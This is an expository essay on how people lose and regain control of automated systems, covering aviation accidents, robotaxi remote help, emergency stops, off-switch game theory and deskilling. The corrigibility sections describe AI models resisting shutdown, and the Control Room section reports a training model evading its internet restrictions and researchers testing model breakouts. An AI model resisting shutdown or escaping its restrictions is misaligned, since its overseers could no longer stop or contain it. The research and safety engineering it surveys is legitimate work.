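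The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Taking over is even harder than watching, because the operator usually has to do it when something is abnormal. This takes more skill than routine operation, but the operator has had less practice than someone who does the job by hand every day.

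Bainbridge also noticed that plant operators who controlled the process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A driver who has ten seconds' notice to take over from a car can't prepare this way. Her last irony was that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

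Most people in the takeover experiments took over without trouble, and people improved with practice, so handbacks can work. But the argument means designers cannot assume that a person who was good at the job before automation will be equally good at taking over when the automation fails. A more reliable machine hands back control less often, but the person taking over is probably less prepared.

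### Air France 447

Pilots usually have more time than drivers. Morrison told Downes that pilots may have several minutes to diagnose a problem and take over, and they train for it in simulators. Even so, one of the worst failed handbacks happened in an airliner.

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. Within a couple of seconds, one of the co-pilots said that he had the controls, which was very fast by the standard of the driving experiments.

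He then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The airspeed readings had recovered after about a minute. The captain came back roughly a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not work out what was wrong either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the handback, killing everyone on board.

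The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The cockpit displays did not clearly show that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds, so the crew had to take control without being told plainly why. The loss of the speed readings also switched off the automatic protection that would normally have prevented a stall. Later, when the measured speed became very low, the software treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

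Other crews had lost their speed readings at cruising height and flown on safely. Keeping the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged would have been enough. This crew didn't survive the handback because they didn't understand it.

Clarke's list fits this accident only if the second condition, handing back control, requires a person who knows enough to take over. The aircraft detected the trouble and immediately released control to qualified people who were in their seats and had minutes to act. That satisfies a narrow reading of the condition, which requires only that the machine release control, but the crew still lost control of the aircraft.

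The autopilot also went from full control to none in an instant. If it had held the nose and power steady for a minute while displaying why it was handing over control, the crew might have had time to understand the problem. Designing this before the accident would have been harder than proposing it afterward, because an autopilot with bad speed readings is not always safe to leave on.

### One person and many robots

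A driver or a pilot has only one machine to take over. Companies that run robot fleets want one person to look after many robots, since the savings mostly disappear if each robot needs its own attendant. People usually compare this to air traffic control, where one controller handles many aircraft.

In *Transitioning to Autonomy* (2015), the rescue-robot researcher Robin Murphy called this comparison a fallacy. When an aircraft is in trouble, the controller advises the pilot, who is sitting in the aircraft and has different skills, but does not become the pilot. A person who takes over a drone remotely has to switch from watching a map to seeing through a camera, and Murphy asked her audience whether they could do that in five to eight seconds. She concluded that assuming the human could take over was unrealistic, and that the machine itself had to be better.

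Robotaxi companies have partly accepted this, since they usually hand back one decision rather than the steering. A paper that the United Kingdom submitted to a UN working group in October 2026 (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026, a site that tracks vehicle rules) distinguishes remote driving, in which a person at a distance drives the vehicle, from remote assistance, in which the person supplies information while the automated system keeps driving. For example, the person might tell the system whether a police officer is waving the car through.

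Remote assistance makes each handback easier, and the car can usually wait safely for a reply. But a company still needs enough people to answer. The average number of helpers who are busy at any moment is

robots × requests per robot per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If 1,000 robots each need one minute of help an hour, helping them takes about 17 people (1,000 ÷ 60). If something makes every robot need help ten times as often, it takes about 167.

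A company with exactly 17 people would struggle even on an ordinary day, because requests do not arrive evenly. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (requests come at random, and most are short but a few are long), a robot would wait an average of about two minutes and 40 seconds. Adding three people would cut the average wait to about six seconds.

It makes almost no difference in a tenfold surge. Each request takes one minute to answer, so 20 people can answer 20 requests a minute. During the surge, each robot runs for about five minutes between requests, so 100 moving robots are enough to keep all the helpers busy. Another 20 robots are getting help, and the remaining 880 are stopped, each waiting about 44 minutes for a helper.

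### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at around the same time that a backlog formed, and those waiting for answers added to the congestion.

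Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the number of people answering them, so it allows only a rough check of the arithmetic. If each of those 7,000 crossings had taken a minute of somebody's time, the total would have been about 117 hours of work, which 15 people could do in eight hours. The true total would be lower because the cars asked for help at only some of the signals. It would be higher because the count leaves out cars that never got through and requests about other problems, but the day's work still looks manageable for a large company. The trouble was probably that so many requests came at once. If a hundred cars at dark junctions ask for help in the same minute, the company needs a hundred people to answer them, or some of the cars have to wait.

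A company that estimates its staffing from normal days assumes that cars' problems are mostly unrelated, but a power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once. Delays can also cause more delays, because a stationary car may block others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which meant that helpers might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

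Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise accident appeared earlier, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing that the same surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, so crews who needed a car moved had trouble reaching help.

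The company paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its longer-term remedy is to send the cars information about power cuts so that they ask for confirmation less often. Waymo says it introduced these requests out of caution when its service was new and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. Fewer requests mean a shorter queue, but the cars then decide more by themselves at junctions where the traffic signals are out. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University, argued instead that regulators need to set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote helpers.

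### Making the transfer smooth

In 2009 Murphy and the human-factors engineer David Woods proposed three laws to replace Asimov's. Asimov's third law required a robot to protect itself. Theirs requires people to give a robot enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as that protection provides a smooth transfer of control to others. Their other two laws require people to deploy robots only to the highest legal and professional standards, and robots to respond to people in ways that fit those people's roles.

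The third law requires a robot to be able both to act on its own and to hand over control. It needs reflexes of its own because help is often late. Murphy and Woods compared a robot without them to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. But the reflexes should allow time for a transfer of control, not replace it. Designers have to work out in advance which situations call for a transfer and who will take over what, so more autonomy creates more need for coordination with people.

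The law does not specify how smooth the handover must be. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, sets times in seconds for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. The car must check that the driver is available, for example from eye and body movements. When it can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over, and it must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start sooner if there is a severe failure.

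At 30 metres per second, a car covers 300 metres in those ten seconds. The lorry 150 metres ahead is too close for a transition demand, and the regulation requires the car to deal with an imminent collision itself. Ten seconds is longer than almost all the average times that Zhang and colleagues collected, but shorter than the slowest responses in both the simulator and the Tesla, so the car needs a safe fallback for drivers who miss the deadline.

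Rules for a wider range of vehicles are coming. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. One part of the package, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the countries concerned have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

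*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the new rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", a person who must resume control on request, from systems that do not. A system that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

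By October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group had already submitted amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The car would reduce its own control gradually as the driver takes over, and could take full control again if the driver is not managing safely. It would stop any films or other entertainment it provides when the transfer starts. To count as ready, a driver would have to be in a position to use the controls, look at the relevant parts of the road and respond appropriately to the transfer, rather than just touch the steering wheel. If there is not enough time to hand back control, the car would go straight to its fallback.

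These proposals come close to what Murphy and Woods asked for and what the Air France crew did not get. They would also address the problem the Macquarie study raised, because the car would assess drivers' readiness by what they do rather than how aware they feel. But a car's cameras can only measure signs of understanding. A driver could look at the road and hold the wheel without knowing why the car is handing back control.

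The requirements do not help people whose car never formally hands over control. A driver-assistance system may steer and brake, but the driver has to supervise throughout and is responsible for everything the car does. UN rules now allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel while using some of these systems. The European Transport Safety Council objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that this turns drivers into passive supervisors who may have to intervene in a split second, which is the same argument Bainbridge made. The car isn't guaranteed to issue a transition demand, so the driver has to notice the trouble as well as take over.

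A company can have enough remote helpers ready to answer every request on most days and far too few on one bad evening. The British paper on remote support suggests considering new requirements for what an automated vehicle does when expected help does not arrive. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

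## Taking control back when the machine does not offer it

Some robot mowers never alert their owners, but they have a red stop button on top that anyone can press. Pressing it is the simplest form of revocation, in which the person starts the transfer of control. An owner with a good stop button is still in charge of the mower, so Clarke's second condition, no handback, is not sufficient for losing control.

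Revoking a machine's control works only if the command reaches the machine in time, the machine complies, and it has a safe state to stop in.

### Commands that arrive late or not at all

The signal delay that keeps staff on Earth from steering a Mars rover also keeps them from stopping it in an emergency. Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there. Suppose the delay is 12 minutes and a rover is driving towards a ledge at 4 centimetres per second. When an operator sees the ledge in a picture, the picture is already 12 minutes old, and the stop command takes another 12 minutes to arrive. Even if the operator decides instantly, the rover travels about 58 metres between taking the picture and receiving the command.

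Staff can't shorten the delay, but they can change what the rover does when it receives no instructions. If they authorise 10 metres at a time, the rover drives for about four minutes, stops, and waits at least 24 minutes for its next instructions. If staff send none, it stays where it is. It stands still for around 85 per cent of the time, but it never goes more than 10 metres beyond what somebody has approved.

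The same method works for a mower with an unreliable radio link. A base station sends it a short signal every second, and the mower stops if it misses three in a row. Stopping is safe because a stationary mower on a lawn rarely hurts anyone.

A drone needs a more complicated response. As Clarke points out, drones depend on commands from the pilot and data from satellites, and they have to cope when either is wrong or missing. A pilot who has lost the link can't revoke anything until it returns, so the drone needs a fallback chosen before take-off, such as hovering, landing on the spot or flying back to where it started. Landing on the spot is suitable over a field but not over a motorway. To fly back, the drone needs its position, which it may not have if the interference that cut its link also blocked the satellite signal.

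### Why stopping can do harm

Clarke writes that an aircraft is inherently dangerous because it has no rest state like that of a ground vehicle. A drone with rotors can hover or reverse until its battery runs low. A fixed-wing drone has to keep up its speed to stay in the air, so the closest it can come to stopping is to circle or land.

Ground vehicles can stop, but sometimes they shouldn't. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and the stationary robotaxis in San Francisco obstructed emergency services. Clarke says that terms such as "fail-safe" and "graceful degradation" are hard to define operationally. One reason is that a machine's safest state depends on where it is and who is nearby.

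An emergency stop can injure someone. Suppose a robot arm is holding a 40-kilogram engine part, and a worker hits the stop button because a colleague has reached underneath. If the button cuts the power and the arm has no brakes, the part falls on the colleague. If the arm has brakes but has already pinned his hand to the bench, the brakes keep it pinned. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop to cut the power either immediately or after a controlled halt, and designers have to choose by assessing the risks. They could fit a separate button for each kind of stop, but a frightened person may press the wrong one. A single button is valuable because a bystander can use it without understanding the machine, even though its response will sometimes be a bad one.

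Clarke found a related problem in an Asimov story in which a person orders a robot not to move, speak or hear anything until someone says its name. If the laws of robotics don't operate while the robot waits, it will stand by while somebody comes to harm. An attacker could disable a robot security guard by telling it to wait. The laws also give an owner's orders no priority over anyone else's, so a stranger could cancel the owner's orders. A designer can require a password before the robot will stop, but then a bystander can't stop it in an emergency.

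### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that together killed 346 people, pilots overrode the automation and it then repeated its command. Boeing had added this automation, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to improve the aircraft's handling when pilots flew by hand with the flaps retracted and the wings at a steep angle to the oncoming air. When a sensor measured too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

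Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left-hand sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain could interrupt MCAS and move the stabiliser back with switches on his control column, but MCAS started again within seconds. The flight recorder shows 21 activations in just over five minutes, and the crew countered every one.

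The captain then asked the first officer to take over. In the last 54 seconds of the flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer moved it back for about 10. He was pulling on the control column with up to 93 pounds of force when the aircraft went into its final dive.

The crew could have stopped MCAS for good by using the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When the same aircraft had the same fault the day before, another crew had used the switches and landed safely, but they didn't mention this in their report on the flight. The accident crew therefore had to work out from the symptoms that the stabiliser was the problem, and neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. Several alerts were active, air traffic controllers kept sending new headings, and the first officer was working through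 the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Indonesian investigators judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Boeing and the US regulator had already told airlines about the cut-out procedure. Preliminary findings from the Ethiopian investigators indicate that the crew used the switches but then couldn't move the stabiliser with the backup hand wheel, which is very difficult to turn at high speed because air presses so hard on the stabiliser. The switches had stopped MCAS, but they had also disconnected the motor that the crew needed to undo what MCAS had done. The crew evidently reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

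Ethiopia's final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), includes tests of the force needed to turn the wheel. According to Flightradar24, the report lists repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause and describes the system's activation as unrecoverable. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* says US investigators agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but objected to a draft that treated it as the only cause. The NTSB (2023) also said that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance.

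The flight the day before the Lion Air accident shows that a crew could stop MCAS. But this was a weak way to take back control, because it worked only if pilots diagnosed an unfamiliar fault within minutes, and before the aircraft was flying too fast to trim by hand. The redesign suggests that Boeing came to a similar view, since pilots no longer have to find the right switch to keep control. Boeing says that MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots can always override it by pulling on the control column.

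### Machines that may have a reason to refuse

MCAS repeated its command because it was programmed to, and it had no plan for a shutdown to disrupt. A machine that plans towards a goal does have such a plan. Asimov's robots, as Clarke observed, may disobey any order that conflicts with the First Law, including an order to shut down. In several of the stories, a robot need not destroy itself on command if doing so would harm a human. A robot nurse watching over a patient could refuse to be switched off for the same reason, and it might be mistaken about the danger.

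A robot can refuse to be switched off without a survival instinct or a law like Asimov's, because almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

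Their model has one human and one robot, which moves first. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human it doesn't know. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot has no interests of its own, so it chooses whichever option has the highest expected value for the human.

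Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human can tell which.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the human blocks the action only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even if the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 99 per cent, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting 9.8. The advantage is then only 0.1, so even a small loss from waiting, which the model leaves out, would cancel it.

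The result depends on the human's choice being informative. If the human tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth 1, halfway between the values of switching off and acting. A robot that treats a press of the off switch as a random event has no reason to protect the switch.

Real people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and a coin. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

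6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 10 per cent, deferring to the human is worth 5. At 40 per cent it is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the robot does better by bypassing them.

The threshold falls as the robot's confidence rises. If *p* is the probability that the action is good, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only when

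e < 1 − p

The robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. When the robot is 99 per cent sure, it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions.

Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, in which it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. For adults they use a more realistic pattern of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

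Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is more valuable when the robot is uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad, but it loses value when the human overrules a guess that was probably right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

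### Objections to the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot is certain of its goal, deferring to a human is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. Designers can make the robot easier to correct by making it less certain, but a very uncertain robot is not much use. In the paper's calculations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Adding more uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

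The model also assumes that the robot can learn what people want only from the human's decision about the switch. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. Critics call a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned everything it can from people, any remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to them. That would be harmless if it had learned correctly, but an off switch is most useful when the robot is confident in something it has learned wrongly.

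This can happen if the designers leave the true goal out of the possibilities the robot considers. A mower might be programmed as if its owner cared only about the height of the grass and the electricity bill. If the owner presses stop to save a hedgehog, no combination of grass height and electricity cost explains the press, so the software treats it as a mistake. Each further press raises its estimate of how often the owner errs. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) constructs cases in which design errors like this remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argues for systems that would still shut down if most of their software were wrong, as long as one small, verified module was right.

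The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models this and finds that a robot helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, a passenger might press stop when the car's sensors have detected a lorry closing fast from behind. The car could be right to ignore the passenger, but to the passenger this would look just like a malfunction.

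### Corrigibility

A "corrigible" machine lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and three co-authors set out the requirements in *Corrigibility* (2015). Such a machine should tolerate being shut down and should not manipulate the people in charge. It should also keep its shutdown mechanism working and make sure any new systems it builds have one.

Soares and colleagues examined a way of making a machine indifferent to being switched off. Suppose a mower is on course to earn 8 points for finishing the lawn. If its designers also award it 8 points whenever somebody switches it off, it gains nothing by preventing this. But it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working, so it has no reason to report a loose wire. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the robot is at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

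A machine that learns from experience may also learn to avoid being interrupted. If an owner always stops the mower near the road, the mower collects fewer points there and may start to avoid the area, even when the grass needs cutting. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods avoid this problem if interruptions are not too frequent. These methods estimate what the best continuation would have earned rather than what the interrupted run earned. The result covers what a machine learns from interruptions, and doesn't give a capable planner a reason to leave its off switch alone.

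Nobody has yet found a general solution. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to sacrifice other goals to do so. Some AI models have acted to avoid being stopped, as The Hans India's *AI Shutdown Failure* reports.

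### Stopping a machine from outside

People can take back control without a machine's cooperation if they can cut off something it depends on. On the 737 MAX, for example, the cut-out switches disconnected the motor that MCAS used. OpenAI has built a similar control for AI models in its research systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and a company policy of not depending on this or any other single safeguard.

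OpenAI's *Control Room* and press reports describe a system in which every job has an identification number. The software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing any output, and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to the software temporarily storing permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, all output stops. That default is sensible for a research job, which can safely stop, but would be terrible for an aircraft in flight.

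The check is separate from each experiment's code, which many researchers write and often change. This makes it fairly close to the small module that Carey recommended, because it can work even if the model's goals are wrong.

A fast stop is useful only if a person or another system triggers it. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a case from September 2026 in which a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as intended, people were unsure whether it should have, and somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert had triggered a 35-second stop, the run would have ended in about 16 minutes.

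An outside stop also fails if the model can run or act somewhere the stop doesn't reach. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system to test its barriers. Control Room can prevent further output, but it can't take back a message a model has already sent.

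## Having no other way to do the task

A research job can safely stop, but a hospital that has closed its manual pharmacy can't do without its dispensing robot. Suppose the robot starts giving some patients the wrong dose. The manager can switch it off, but 400 patients need their drugs tonight, so she will leave it running unless she thinks its errors will do more harm than a night without drugs.

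The third condition is that people have no alternative means of doing the task. Clarke would excuse this only where a person can "willingly forego" the function. "Willingly" matters because people can stop almost any machine if they are prepared to suffer for it. A film crew can go without aerial shots when its drone malfunctions, but the hospital can't go without drugs, so by Clarke's standard it should have kept another way to dispense them. It might still forgo part of the function, for example by postponing operations so that a few nurses could supply the most urgent patients by hand.

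### The cost of stopping

Suppose an operator suspects that a machine is about to fail. Let *p* be the chance of failure, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the cost of stopping the machine. If stopping prevents the loss entirely, an operator who wants to keep average losses low will leave the machine running as long as

p × L < C, or p < C ÷ L

With a loss of 10 million, the highest risk the operator will accept depends on what stopping costs:

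| What happens if the machine stops | Cost of stopping | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff take over within minutes. | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Staff take over after a day of preparation. | 100,000 | 1% |
| Nobody can take over for weeks. | 1 million | 10% |
| Stopping is as bad as the failure itself. | 10 million | any risk |

The operator has the same button and the same right to press it in every row, but accepts a hundred times more risk in the third row than in the first. Dependence comes in degrees, which Clarke's yes-or-no condition doesn't capture, and the operator has control in name only well before the last row.

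The rule assumes that the operator bears the whole loss. If patients and insurers bear four fifths of it, the operator's loss is only 2 million. Stopping costs 1 million, so the operator will then keep going at any risk below 50 per cent.

Weighing the cost of stopping a machine against the risk of running it can justify the same gamble repeatedly. Suppose stopping costs 1 million a day, and running carries a 5 per cent daily risk of a failure that would cost less than 20 million. Running is then the cheaper choice, on average, every day. After two weeks, the chance of at least one failure is about 51 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

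### Three kinds of dependence

Some machines do things that no person could do. Most aircraft tend to return to level flight after a gust, but engineers make some fighters unstable so that they can turn faster. A small disturbance then grows by itself:

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here x₀ is the initial disturbance and *T* is the time it takes to double. If *T* is 0.15 seconds and the pilot needs 0.3 seconds to react, the disturbance is four times its original size before the pilot has moved. After one second it is about a hundred times as large. Training cannot make a pilot react fast enough, so switching off the flight computer would destroy the aircraft, and the pilot's only way to abandon the flight is to eject.

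The X-29, an experimental aircraft that NASA flew in the 1980s, was so unstable that its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. It carried three digital computers, with analogue ones in reserve. For a physical task like this, the alternative is another machine. Clarke's wording does not clearly allow for that, because he asks for a way other than a robotic system.

In a second kind of dependence, people could do the task without the machine, and perhaps once did, but they are out of practice. In the third kind, an organisation has removed the staff, equipment or institutions that the old method needed. In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters that let ships and aircraft find their position without satellites. Even navigators who remembered how to use Loran-C could no longer do so there. In 2018 Congress passed a law calling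 for a land-based backup for satellite timing signals.

Organisations remove backups for understandable reasons. A backup is harder to justify when the machine is more reliable, because it is needed less often. Suppose a failure would cost 10 million, and stopping the machine costs 1 million without a backup but 10,000 with one. On a day when the risk of failure is 5 per cent, an operator without a backup keeps going at an expected loss of 500,000, while an operator with one stops and pays 10,000, which saves 490,000. If such a day comes every year, the backup is worth up to 490,000 a year, but if it comes once in 20 years, the backup is worth only 24,500 a year and an accountant may well cut it.

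### What pilots forget

The best evidence on lost skill comes from airline pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and without the display that tells them how to move the controls, but most could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well.

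The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When asked to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have given up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all of them still knew how to tune the equipment, but they failed to check the chart and work out what came next, which the computer normally did for them.

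The researchers also blocked the simulated airspeed probes, much as ice had done on Air France 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that skills survive better in people who follow what the automation is doing, but with only 16 pilots, this is weak evidence. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without automation, so it can't show how much of the poor performance was due to forgetting.

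Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline picked nearly all of them at random, which avoided a sample of confident volunteers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days and the first officers 16.6. When the autopilot failed before landing, seven captains (26 per cent) flew outside the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two first officers (7 per cent).

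This looks worse than Casner's result for hand flying, but the licensing limit is stricter than the full-scale deviations that Casner's team counted. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly separated these explanations by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or the time since flight school. The difference in aircraft may still be part of the explanation.

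Pilots may not know how much of their manual flying skill they have lost. Gillen (*Diminishing Skills?*, 2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck's team, the pilots had overrated their own skills. An airline that asked its pilots whether they could manage without the autopilot would then underestimate how hard it would be to stop using it.

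### What endoscopists may or may not forget

Endoscopists pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

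Several things besides the software changed in those months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and nearly doubled their examinations. The two centres that started with the highest rates had the biggest drops, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Even with the software, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, below the original rate, so either the software helped very little or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

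A Norwegian trial found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. They measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
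|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced endoscopists did no better with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. If so, using it was unlikely to weaken their skills. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists also performed few examinations in the last phase.

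Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. When the researchers measured unassisted work, the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect, if real, may therefore fade once endoscopists stop using the software. The Polish endoscopists also had plenty of practice working without help, since they did 47 per cent of their examinations that way after the software arrived. If they got worse anyway, it was probably because they had become less attentive, rather than because they had forgotten how to look.

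There is even some evidence that training with the software helps. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with the software got better results in later examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only the Polish study. For now, the evidence that automation erodes skill is much stronger for pilots than for doctors.

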